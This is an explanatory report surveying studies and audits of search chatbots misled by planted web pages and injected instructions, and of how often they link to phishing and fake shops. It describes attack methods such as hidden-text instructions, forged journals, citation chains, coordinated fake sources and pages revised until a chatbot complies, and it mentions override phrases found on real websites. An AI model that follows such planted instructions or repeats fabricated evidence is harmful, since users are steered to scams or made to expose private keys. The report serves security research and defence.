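The rates apply only when a planted page is in the results. If one in ten searches returned a planted page, a rate of 37.2% would equal about 3.7% of all searches.

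### Six kinds of planted content

| Type | What the diabetes example contained | Results replaced | Endorsements in 572 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A neutral article, with hidden text asking AI systems to present the product as an established option | 1 | 2 (0.3%) |
| Hidden false fact | The same article, with hidden text describing an invented study that favoured the product | 1 | 14 (2.4%) |
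| Misleading snippet | A snippet ranking the product first, above an article that never mentions it | 1 | 7 (1.2%) |
| Forged authority | A scientific review in a fake journal | 1 | 81 (14.2%) |
| False agreement | An institution's briefing, a forum thread and a news article that all recommend the product | 3 | 142 (24.8%) |
| Citation chain | A forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum thread that cites both | 3 | 213 (37.2%) |

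The first two rows give the fairest comparison between an instruction and a false fact, because only the wording of the hidden text differed. The visible article and the five hiding places in its code were the same. The false fact worked 14 times and the instruction twice, but eight of those 14 successes were on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference is much less certain for the other models.

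Putting the false claim in plain view made a bigger difference. A forged authority worked about six times as often as a hidden false fact, although both attacks replaced only one result. In the hidden-text tests, the visible article never mentioned the product, so the model had little reason to recommend it. Chen and colleagues did not test a visible instruction, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to hiding the text. Their hidden instructions asked only for a recommendation, so the 0.3% figure does not show how often a model would ask a user for a phone number.

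The researchers think fabricated evidence works better because developers have trained models to refuse instructions in outside text, and a fake journal article contains no instructions.

Success also depended on the subject. The citation chain worked in 65.7% of consumer technology cases and 42.0% of legal ones, but in 23.1% of health cases and 18.2% of financial ones. This may be because unfamiliar software seems more plausible than an unfamiliar treatment.

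### How older models responded

Hidden instructions had worked much better a year earlier. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 cases, divided equally among five kinds of harm, including prompt injection and misinformation. It tested most models on 9 September 2025 and the Claude 4.5 models on 15 November. In each case, it added one unreliable page after the genuine results of the first search.

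Attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4.1-mini in a simple set-up that searched once, using the user's exact words, with an overall success rate of 90.5%. The model followed injected instructions in 88.9% of cases and repeated misinformation in 96.7%. When the same model ran as a deep-research agent, it followed injected instructions in only 9.4% of cases but still repeated misinformation in 77.2%, possibly because such an agent breaks the question up and reviews what it has found before answering, and a false claim survives those steps more easily than an injected instruction does.

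Some newer models of the time resisted injection well. GPT-5 followed none of the injected instructions when it could decide when to search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall rate in that set-up, at 4.6%.

Dong and colleagues' rates may seem surprisingly high next to SearchGEO's, given that they used a single page in an unfavourable position. The age of the models is one explanation, and the choice of cases is another. The researchers kept a case only if the planted page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same harm did not occur without the page. Only 60 of 883 candidate injections met both conditions, compared with 60 of 318 misinformation cases. An ordinary injection would therefore have done worse than those in the test, and even on a small model, working injections were harder to produce than working falsehoods. The researchers warn that their rates do not estimate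 how often products fail in real use.

### Why one model's score does not carry over

These are the SearchGEO results for each model, starting with the most easily misled:

| Model | All six types | Hidden instruction | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 2.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 0.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
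| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 0.0% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
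| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most resistant models seemed to avoid being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted results might be coordinated and used the other results to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, so Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on knowledge from its training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.90 times on average but was misled more often than either.

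Prior knowledge is less useful when the subject is new. In a smaller test, users asked for a "skill", an add-on for an AI agent, and three planted pages recommended one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in 17 of 18 cases and the newer GPT-5.5 in 16. Text hidden in a page's code had never worked on GPT-5.4-mini in the main test, but here it worked in all four cases on that model and in three of four on GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the invented skills, although it also rejected some genuine software.

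Claude's perfect score did not carry over to another experiment from the same month. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten search results for each of 225 products, most of the results in Chinese. They replaced the leading brand name in the top three pages with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO, did so in 13.3%, the lowest rate among the 12 models tested.

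The altered pages were real reviews with one name changed, so little in them looked like a coordinated campaign. The models also could not search again. These conditions probably explain part of Claude's much worse result, but they don't explain why Gemini 3 Flash did better.

Luo and Chen found that the attacks succeeded least often in categories where the models already had information about the real brands. The average success rate was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Answers that recommended the fake brand also tended to include made-up support, such as community discussions that the altered pages did not mention.

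### Tests on newer models

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for ten models, several of them newer than any in SearchGEO. The models answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted ones. The planted pages contained no instructions. They promoted the same invented brands in three ways: a bare claim, a claim worked into a guide or review, and a claim backed by false ratings, certificates and reports.

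The rates below cover only cases in which the invented brand appeared in the model's input. They were measured with the standard prompt, which does not warn about unreliable pages.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with false support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
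| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |

Each percentage seems to rest on about 60 cases, so small differences mean little. False support made the deception harder to recognise, though it did not mislead every model more often. GPT-5.5 scored the models from 0 to 2 on how well they identified unreliable evidence, and the average fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims with false support. Models searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new, genuine page in only about 2% of cases.

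These rates show that the problem persists in newer models. They are higher than most of those in SearchGEO, but they don't show that newer models are easier to mislead. Shoppers routinely come across unfamiliar brands, so recommending one is less suspicious than recommending an unknown diabetes treatment. Bi and colleagues did not test hidden instructions, so there is still no direct comparison of the two methods on these models.

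Results also conflict on whether longer reasoning helps. Luo and Chen found that turning reasoning off made Qwen3.5-9B less vulnerable by 18 percentage points. Bi and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3.8-27B, which was 16 points less vulnerable with reasoning on. The models in Bi and colleagues' test could run another search to check something doubtful, while those in Luo and Chen's could only reason for longer about the same ten pages. Qwen3.8-27B is also newer and larger than Qwen3.5-9B.

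### Three different sources or three copies

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash to find out why several planted pages worked better than one. Repeating the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. When the pages looked like different kinds of sources, the success rate for false agreement rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The citation chain showed the same pattern. The model appeared to treat the different pages as independent confirmation, although one person could have written them all.

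The position of the three pages made no statistically significant difference. False agreement worked in 77.3% of cases when the pages were at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. The test used only about 44 questions for each position, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

When only one page is altered, its position in the search results can matter a great deal. When Luo and Chen altered only the first result, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand in 27% of cases. Across the six open models they tested, altering a page lower down worked only 1–4% of the time. The other pages still named real brands, so little in the results favored a name that appeared once, far down the list.

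Research reports follow a different pattern. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) gave false documents to two open-source deep-research agents, each tested with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Without a false document, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did, and adding up to four more never raised the average above 61.0%. The false document's position in the search results hardly mattered. For many of these research questions, it may have been the only document to address the point directly.

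Presentation mattered more, with documents written like research papers succeeding in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the same conclusion in a social media post. Timing had the largest effect. A document that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded in 85.5% of cases, about twice the rate for one that arrived at the start. When a document arrives early, the agent's later searches may turn up something that contradicts it.

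Google's Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports after reading one document and 54% after three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply these documents as the user's own files, though, and the agent may give more weight to files than to pages it finds on the web.

The models often accepted false documents when writing a report, even though they could recognise them as false when asked to check them. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check every document, and kept only those that all five identified as false. Three of those five models later ran the agents.

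Accurate pages can also mislead a chatbot. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted accurate pages that answered a slightly different question from the user's. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 65.0% to 52.7%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell only from 74.3% to 71.0%. A dishonest seller could use this by publishing a truthful page that closely matches a common request but describes a product without a feature the user asked for.

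### Answers that moved without endorsing

An attacker can gain something even if the chatbot doesn't recommend the product. In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4-mini also scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim. A neutral mention of the product scored 0.25, and presenting it as a possible option alongside genuine advice scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues then subtracted the tested model's score with untouched search results. They called an answer a "silent shift" if the difference was at least 0.3 and the answer contained no endorsement.

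Of the 2,973 attacked answers that did not endorse the product, 183 (6.2%) had silent shifts. The rate was 15.0% for the citation chain, 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for false agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which endorsed nothing, had eight silent shifts in 264 answers.

The measure is rough. Some silent shifts were as large as 0.97, which should mean the answer recommends the product outright, so the two judgements probably conflict in those cases. Some answers based on untouched results also scored highly, because a few of the health reference answers were more cautious than current medical guidelines. Hidden text and misleading snippets produced silent shifts at rates of 2.5–2.7%, much of which may be noise. The citation chain's rate is well above that and harder to dismiss as noise.

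A careful reader might notice something wrong with an answer that did endorse the product. GPT-5.4-mini rated how credible each answer looked, without knowing whether there had been an attack. Answers that endorsed the product averaged 0.39 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.79. Asking the chatbot to check its own answer would reveal less. On consumer technology questions, the models gave their own compromised answers an average of 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini gave them 0.30. No people took part, so it is unclear whether users would be as suspicious as GPT-5.4-mini's ratings suggest.

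### Attackers who revise their pages

Chen and colleagues used the same planted text on all 13 models and did not revise it when it failed. But a criminal can ask a public chatbot the target question, see what it recommends and rewrite the page until the answer changes. The near-zero rate for hidden instructions therefore shows only that most of these models resisted one set of texts, and they might not resist instructions repeatedly adjusted to get past a particular model.

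In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models acting as attackers could change their approach over several turns, and they succeeded in 108 of 945 contests (11.4%) against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defenders were general AI agents, not search chatbots, and the attackers exchanged messages with them directly, which a web page's author does not do. Results varied widely with the task. In repeat tests, attackers using fabricated authority beat Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none, but those trying to extract a secret beat Opus in 30 of 60 and Gemini in three.

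Attackers can also adapt fabricated evidence to the way a search chatbot works. *EcoGEO* (2026) describes a set of linked pages built around a chatbot's likely path. The first page looks like a buying guide so that the chatbot will open it. It leads to other pages that describe the product consistently in the style of different sources. In the *Breadcrumbing* experiments by Li and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), further searches often diluted the effect of a single planted page. The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker could add one coordinated result to every search.

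A seller can also combine the two methods. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one seller's page in each of 600 shopping cases to promote a product that poorly matched the user's needs. Their 22 versions included false claims, missing warnings, instructions to the model and mixtures of these. With the most effective version, the share of cases in which the product reached the top three rose by 83.2 percentage points.

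## How often do search chatbots link to phishing sites and fake shops?

In most of the experiments with fabricated evidence, researchers gave the model the false page themselves. Auditors of real products instead ask questions, let the chatbot search the open web, and check where its links lead. They count a malicious site only if the chatbot finds it and shows it to the user, so the resulting rate covers both steps.

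Four audits give figures, which range from 1.7% to 47%. Much of the difference comes from what the auditors asked and counted. Luo and colleagues ran the earliest audit around the end of 2024. Netcraft tested login questions in 2025, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, and ran a larger test in June 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tested shopping questions in September 2026.

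| Audit | What they tested | Questions | What counted as bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, around the end of 2024 | ChatGPT Search, Grok, Perplexity Pro, TextCortex, Copilot, Doubao, Kimi | 100 searches built from known malicious sites | Phishing, scams and malware, but also piracy, gambling and adult sites | 47% of 700 responses |
| Netcraft, 2025 | GPT-4.1 models, without web search | Where to log in to 50 brands | Any domain the brand did not control | 34% of 97 domains |
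| Netcraft, June 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Login pages of large banks and shops | Live sites under an attacker's control | 1.7% of 2,905 responses; 0.28% of 20,706 links |
| Podqi, September 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | Where to buy 151 brands | Impostor shops, suspected counterfeit sellers, abandoned domains | About 9% of 6,795 answers |

### Searches built from known malicious sites

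Luo and colleagues started with about 24,000 addresses from three services that track malicious websites. They dropped sites that were offline, lacked a valid security certificate or blocked automated reading, and checked the rest by hand until they had 325. GPT-4o then reduced each site's title, headings and description to five keywords, and the researchers picked 100 of these lists at random. The keywords for a fake page about the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, for example, could include "MetaMask", "gateway" and "recovery mode".

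The researchers typed each keyword list into all seven products and graded every malicious site that came up, not only the one the keywords came from. The table shows how many of each product's 100 responses received each grade. A response with several malicious sites received the grade of the worst one. For the last column, the researchers repeated the test after using GPT-4o to turn each list into a full question.

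| Product | Cited without a warning | Cited with a warning or the official site | Only in the source list | Cited without a warning, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 9 | 40 | 5 |
| Grok | 41 | 7 | 21 | 44 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| Copilot | 14 | 12 | No list shown | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 21 | 10 | 18 |
| Kimi | 32 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
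| All seven | 169 | 68 | 100 | 165 |

The paper gives the share of risky responses as 47%, but its counts add up to 337 of 700, or 48%. In 100 of those responses, the malicious site appeared only in the list of sources, which users usually have to open. Responses that cited a malicious site without any warning made up 24%.

ChatGPT found about three malicious sites per search but cited only 13.2% of them in its answers, while Perplexity cited 70.7% of those it found.

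Luo and colleagues conclude that full questions are generally safer than keywords. They were clearly safer with ChatGPT, where the number of responses with no malicious site rose from 39 to 60. But across all seven products, the number of citations without a warning hardly changed, because Doubao and Kimi did worse with full questions. Both refused keyword lists containing words such as "gambling" but answered when the same words appeared in a polite question.

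The high rates are weak evidence about everyday searches, because each search used a malicious site's own wording, which is a good way to find that site and others like it. The results also combine bank phishing with pirated films and online casinos. In one example that resembles a normal request, TextCortex was asked where to download the Chinese version of the messaging app LINE and presented a malicious site as the official one.

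The Fudan University researchers also began with sites they knew to be bad, and found that nine search chatbots kept out 99.78% of them. One reason for the difference is that they checked only whether the original spam site reached the final references, while Luo and colleagues counted any malicious site anywhere in the response. The two teams also used different products and kinds of sites, so both results could be correct.

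Luo and colleagues then entered malicious addresses with no other text, as someone might to find out more about a link. The results were often worse. Grok opened 49 of the sites that had previously appeared only in its source list, and it cited 48 of them in its answer, 40 without a warning. ChatGPT did this less often, but it still cited 18 of 53 such sites without a warning. Most of the products simply summarised the page, so someone who wanted a suspicious link checked might get a summary of what the fraudster had written.

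The researchers also tested whether a chatbot could tell a real site from an imitation. They built a website for an invented wildlife database and, about three weeks later, a copy at a similar address. On the copy, they wrote that it was the official site and that readers should not trust the original. On Perplexity, all eight models they tried treated the copy as genuine and attached warnings to the original. Six used only the copy's content in their answers.

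A bank would have an advantage here because many other sites link to it and mention it. Both wildlife sites were new, so Perplexity had little information about them beyond their own content. The same is largely true of new companies and services.

A similar test shows how a false page could collect a user's private key without asking for it in the chat. The researchers published technical instructions for an invented cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that would send the key to the platform. All eight models repeated the code and explained where to insert the key.

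### Login addresses that do not exist

A model without web search can still make up a web address, though it cannot retrieve a phishing page. In 2025, Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. It used questions a customer might ask, such as a request for the login page from someone who had lost their bookmark.

Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (full site names) on 97 domains (the part of the name that can be registered). The brand in question owned 64 of the domains. Of the 33 it did not control (34%), 28 were unregistered, inactive or "parked" (owned by someone but with no real site), and five belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses.

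None of the 33 domains was a phishing site when Netcraft checked. But an attacker could ask the model the same questions and buy one of the unregistered domains it gives, without having to get a page into search results.

How well this would work depends on how often the model invents the same address. If it makes up a new one each time, a criminal who buys one will get few visitors. Netcraft doesn't report how many times each address appeared. It argues that brands can't protect themselves by buying all the likely names first, because there are too many variations.

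Chatbots gave wrong addresses more often for credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized companies than for global firms. Netcraft attributes this to smaller brands appearing less in the models' training data, which leaves the models to guess. Customers of smaller brands may also be less able to recognise a wrong address, since a small credit union's real one is often an abbreviation that outsiders would not guess.

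Netcraft's 34% is the share of distinct domains that were wrong, not the share of answers, so it does not support Netcraft's conclusion that "more than one in three users" might land on somebody else's site. If a model answers the same question ten times, giving the bank's real address eight times and a different invented address each of the other two times, it has produced three domains, two of them wrong. Netcraft's method would give an error rate of 67%, although only 20% of the answers were wrong. Models tend to repeat a correct, well-known address and vary their mistakes, so the share of users who would have received a wrong address was probably well below 34%.

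Netcraft also described a case involving a real search chatbot, Perplexity. Someone asked it for the Wells Fargo login address because their bookmark wasn't working. The top link led to an imitation of the bank's page built with Google Sites, a free website builder, and the real site was further down. Perplexity had found the phishing page through its search rather than making up the address.

Pages like this are difficult for both auditors and filters because the domain belongs to Google and isn't malicious itself. Luo and colleagues removed harmful pages on otherwise harmless domains from their collection, so the Wells Fargo page would not have been among the sites behind their 100 searches.

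### Live phishing pages in June 2026

For its 2026 test, Netcraft used products that search the web, and counted only links to live sites that an attacker controlled, such as phishing pages and malware downloads. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the online accounts of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. The percentages it published convert to fairly small counts:

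0.017 × 2,905 ≈ 49 responses with a malicious link

0.0028 × 20,706 ≈ 58 malicious links

A typical response contained about seven links. The 58 malicious links were spread over 49 responses, so most of those responses must have had just one, usually among several harmless links. The user's risk then depends on where the malicious link appears and how the chatbot describes it.

In one of Netcraft's examples, Copilot's top link for Wells Fargo was a phishing page at an address that misspelled the bank's name. In another, someone asked an AI search tool for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store, and the tool recommended a fake shop that could take their money or payment details. The shop seemed to use AI-generated pictures.

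Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but Netcraft gives no rate for any of the four products and does not name the models behind them. A Gemini user, for example, can't tell from the 1.7% figure whether their risk is near that level or near zero.

If every response were independent, chance alone would put the true rate for questions like these between about 1.2% and 2.2%. The responses probably weren't independent, because Netcraft asked about the same brands in several ways, and a single phishing page that ranked well for one bank could account for a good part of the 49. In that case, taking down that page would noticeably lower the rate.

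The choice of brands probably lowers the rate too. Large banks have well-known domains and long histories on the web, and many pay someone to find and remove imitations. The test doesn't cover the credit unions and regional banks that did badly in 2025.

### Why the two Netcraft figures are not a trend

The 34% and 1.7% results, a year apart, were measured differently, so they don't show that the problem shrank. The 34% was a share of distinct domains from models that answered from memory, and it counted every domain the brand did not own. The 1.7% was a share of responses from products that searched the web, and it counted only live malicious sites.

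Under the 2026 definition, none of the 33 wrong domains in the 2025 results was malicious, because all were inactive or belonged to legitimate businesses. The rate would then have risen from 0% to 1.7%, reversing the trend. This comparison is just as misleading, because the models in 2025 could not find phishing pages that had gone up since their training.

The 2025 definition can't be applied to the 2026 results either. A search chatbot explaining how to log in may reasonably link to a news article or an app store, which don't belong to the bank, and Netcraft does not say how many links were of this kind.

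Netcraft interprets the change as a shift in risk from addresses that models invent to real malicious pages that they retrieve. It expects criminals to rely on GEO rather than on what it calls "slop-squatting" (registering names that a model might make up). This is plausible, because a model with search can look up an address instead of guessing it. But two tests of different systems can't show that one risk has replaced the other, and the shopping test later in 2026 found that search chatbots still invent addresses.

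Netcraft also treats its 2026 result as confirmation that scammers are using GEO. But an ordinary phishing page could turn up in the results too, so the links to malicious pages don't show that anyone wrote those pages with a chatbot in mind.

### Fake shops and lesser-known brands

Podqi asked about shopping and defined bad links more broadly. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Podqi asked which websites were best for buying a brand, whether the brand shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. The 151 brands ranged from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. If Podqi divided its 6,795 answers evenly, it collected 15 per brand from each chatbot.

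Podqi found a risky site in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These figures include answers that told the shopper to stay away from the site. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% gave the link without comment and 9% warned against it.

The three chatbots together therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers:

0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05

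ChatGPT gave warnings in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, compared with the 9% average. If the test's answers were split evenly among the three chatbots, ChatGPT would have given roughly 43 of the 55 or so warnings, and Perplexity and Gemini together only about a dozen in more than 400 risky answers. ChatGPT's 8% therefore somewhat overstates its risk compared with the other two figures.

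In one error, Perplexity described an unrelated shop with a similar web address as the official website of the streetwear brand Stüssy. It called the shop "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items", according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026).

Questions about regional shops and international delivery were the riskiest, with a suspicious address in 16% of answers. Antipov reports that the chatbots sometimes made up regional sites for brands that had none. An impostor who sets up such a site faces little competition, because the brand has no page about a local shop and the user's question implies that one exists.

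Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones. Netcraft found a similar pattern for banks in 2025, although only one of the two tests used web search. Smaller brands appear less often in a model's training data and have fewer genuine pages that can outrank a fake.

Podqi's count included some sites that were not dangerous at the time. Abandoned domains were included because a fraudster could later buy one and inherit the chatbot's recommendation. The count also included sellers of suspected counterfeits, who may take the money and send a poor copy, which is a different harm from stealing card details. The published accounts do not break the count down by type of site.

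Focal News attributes a higher figure to Podqi, reporting that more than 18% of the chatbots' answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website", twice the 9% in the other accounts. It doesn't explain what made a website invalid. Both figures seem to come from the same test, so adding invalid websites was enough to double the result.

The share of answers with a risky site also changed quickly, falling from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of testing in September. The companies may have improved their filters, or some of the sites may have gone offline. Either way, the rate from one week in September is a poor guide to the rate in December. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

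New fake shops also keep appearing. Spokeo, a company that aggregates data about people and businesses, had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November 2026. Its co-founder Harrison Tang says in CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) that AI has made building a website much easier. Spokeo did not measure how often chatbots recommended the fake shops.

### ESET's warning without a rate

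In all of these audits, the auditors wrote the questions themselves. Data from real conversations would be more useful, and the antivirus company ESET appears to have some. ESET New Zealand said in *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (14 September 2026) that ChatGPT was "routinely" sending users to high-risk websites, including fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages.

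One short note describes the method. For 30 days, researchers analysed web addresses and other content in ChatGPT's output, using ESET's "global telemetry", the data its products send back. They looked for addresses already on ESET's blocklist, links to "potentially unwanted" programs, and malicious code that ChatGPT had written or referred to. "Potentially unwanted" is the security industry's term for software such as adware, which is often a nuisance rather than a fraud.

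ESET gives no number of links, conversations or users, so "routinely" could mean one answer in 20 or one in 20,000. The 35% figure in the release is phishing's share of all the threats ESET detected in New Zealand in July, and doesn't measure how often chatbots link to phishing sites. The data support only the conclusion that ChatGPT showed some users links that ESET had already classified as unsafe.

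### Auditors who sell protection

In April, before it issued the warning, ESET (2026) previewed browser features to guard against malicious links in chatbots' answers. The features went on sale in October, about six weeks after the New Zealand release, according to Pinto (2026) in *ESET introduz proteção para ChatGPT e reforça segurança do iPhone*. The product scans ChatGPT's responses and places a warning icon next to a suspicious link, according to ESET's *AI Conversation Security*. ESET plans to add support for Gemini and Copilot.

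Netcraft and Podqi have a similar interest. Netcraft detects phishing sites for brands and gets them taken down, and it advises brands to do this in both of its articles. Podqi looks for counterfeits and other infringements on behalf of brand owners. Of the groups that measured bad links, only Luo and colleagues are university researchers, and they released the code for the filter they built.

A company that sells protection may still count correctly, and it may recognise phishing pages better than anyone else. Its commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks and which percentage it puts in the headline, as with Netcraft's "one in three". But Netcraft later published the much lower figure of 1.7%, along with the totals readers need to work out the counts.

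Consumer organisations have less reason to exaggerate, but they have mostly not measured how often chatbots link to malicious sites. Which? put 40 questions to each of six AI tools and had the quality of their advice assessed, but it did not calculate a rate of malicious links. Its complaint about tax refunds concerned companies that charge high fees, not criminals.

None of the auditors put the same questions to an ordinary search engine. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because people who stop using a chatbot will mostly go back to search results, where criminals have placed fake shops and login pages for years. Luo and colleagues write that deceiving a search chatbot is often cheaper than manipulating a conventional search engine, but they didn't test one. Netcraft blamed AI rather than search optimization for Perplexity's Wells Fargo link, but didn't show what Google or Bing returned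 for the same question.

A fair comparison of search engines and chatbots would be simple to design. An auditor would put each question to both on the same day and record the position of every malicious result. The comparison would also need real users, because a search engine that lists a phishing page ninth may do less harm than a chatbot that recommends the same page by name.

Invented addresses are a risk that chatbots have added, however common they are. An ordinary search engine lists pages it has already found, so it does not make up a login address that nobody has registered.

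### Which rate fits an ordinary user?

Netcraft's finding that 1.7% of responses contained a malicious link is the closest match for someone who asks how to log in to a large bank or shop. Netcraft asked natural questions, tested products that searched the web, and counted links that were dangerous at the time. A user who clicked one link at random would reach a malicious page only about 0.28% of the time, because most of the other links in those responses were harmless. The chance would be 1.7% if the malicious link always came first and the user always clicked it. The chance for a real user is probably between the two. A browser that blocks known phishing sites could lower it, but none of the audits took this into account.

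These are rates per question. If each question carried a separate 1.7% chance, someone who asked ten would have about a 16% chance of seeing at least one malicious link:

1 − 0.983<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.16

The risk is uneven because each person tends to ask about the same few companies. Most users would see no bad links, but customers of a bank with a prominent fake site might see the same bad link repeatedly.

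Podqi's result is the best available for shopping questions. The 5% of answers that recommended a risky site are more relevant than the 9% that merely contained one. The 5% figure is probably too high for someone asking where to buy a famous brand in their own country, because Podqi included many of the questions that cause the most trouble. It could be too low for someone looking for a small foreign label's local shop.

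No audit has measured how often chatbots give malicious links in answers to questions that aren't about logins or shops, which are most of the questions people ask. There is also no current figure for customers of small banks and credit unions, who had the worst results in 2025, because Netcraft's later test didn't include them.

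## What do the hidden instructions on real websites ask for?

Researchers can search the web for instructions addressed to AI systems, which are better evidence than phishing links that someone wrote a page with chatbots in mind. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that helped the researchers collect 15,387 instances of indirect prompt injection. Most of these try to make an AI system produce nonsense or stop using the page. Only 13 try to extract data, and none of those appears to ask a user for personal details.

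### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 edition, which covered 24.8 million hosts (full site names). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or take on a new role. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers.

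About half of the 31,206 matches were real injections. Many others came from tutorials, news articles and code examples about injections. Two reviewers sorted the matches by hand, often judging similar ones as a group, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. The exception was response headers, the technical notes that a server sends with a page, where they counted every match as real. Headers supplied just over half of the final total. This probably caused few errors, because an order to disregard earlier instructions has no ordinary use in a header.

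Only the Common Crawl results can show how common injections are, because the researchers took nothing from the other two services except records that already matched a phrase. Common Crawl contained injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 1 page in 124,000

285 / 24.8 million ≈ 1 host in 87,000

The full collection covers 2,042 hosts, but a single operator or piece of software may account for half of them. An X-LLM header appeared on 1,017 hosts, and an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text forever appeared on 1,018. These are probably the same hosts, since the counts are so close.

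### Where the text sits

Response headers, which browsers never display, held 7,887 of the injections. Another 1,996 were in structured data, the machine-readable labels that help search engines interpret a page. Code comments held 675, and page titles and other metadata held 221. Khodayari and colleagues counted all of these as invisible because none is part of the page a visitor sees.

The other 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements, which a browser would normally display. In January 2026 the researchers opened these pages in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for them to load, and checked whether a person could see the text. They looked for tiny type, text that blended into the background, and text behind another element or outside the window. They classed 2,703 injections as hidden and 236 as visible. The text was gone in 1,583 cases, and the page did not load in the remaining 86.

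The test may overstate how much of the text was invisible. It counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility standard for ordinary text. Mid-grey type on a white page can fall just below that and still be readable. Text outside the window may also include lines a visitor could reach by scrolling down.

Website operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. The remaining 220 (1.8%) were in comments, forum posts and similar contributions. Greshake had warned that an attacker could use a comment on someone else's site, but few people seem to have tried this on the pages in Common Crawl.

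### Nonsense, warnings and advertising

The researchers grouped the injections by purpose. Some had more than one, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
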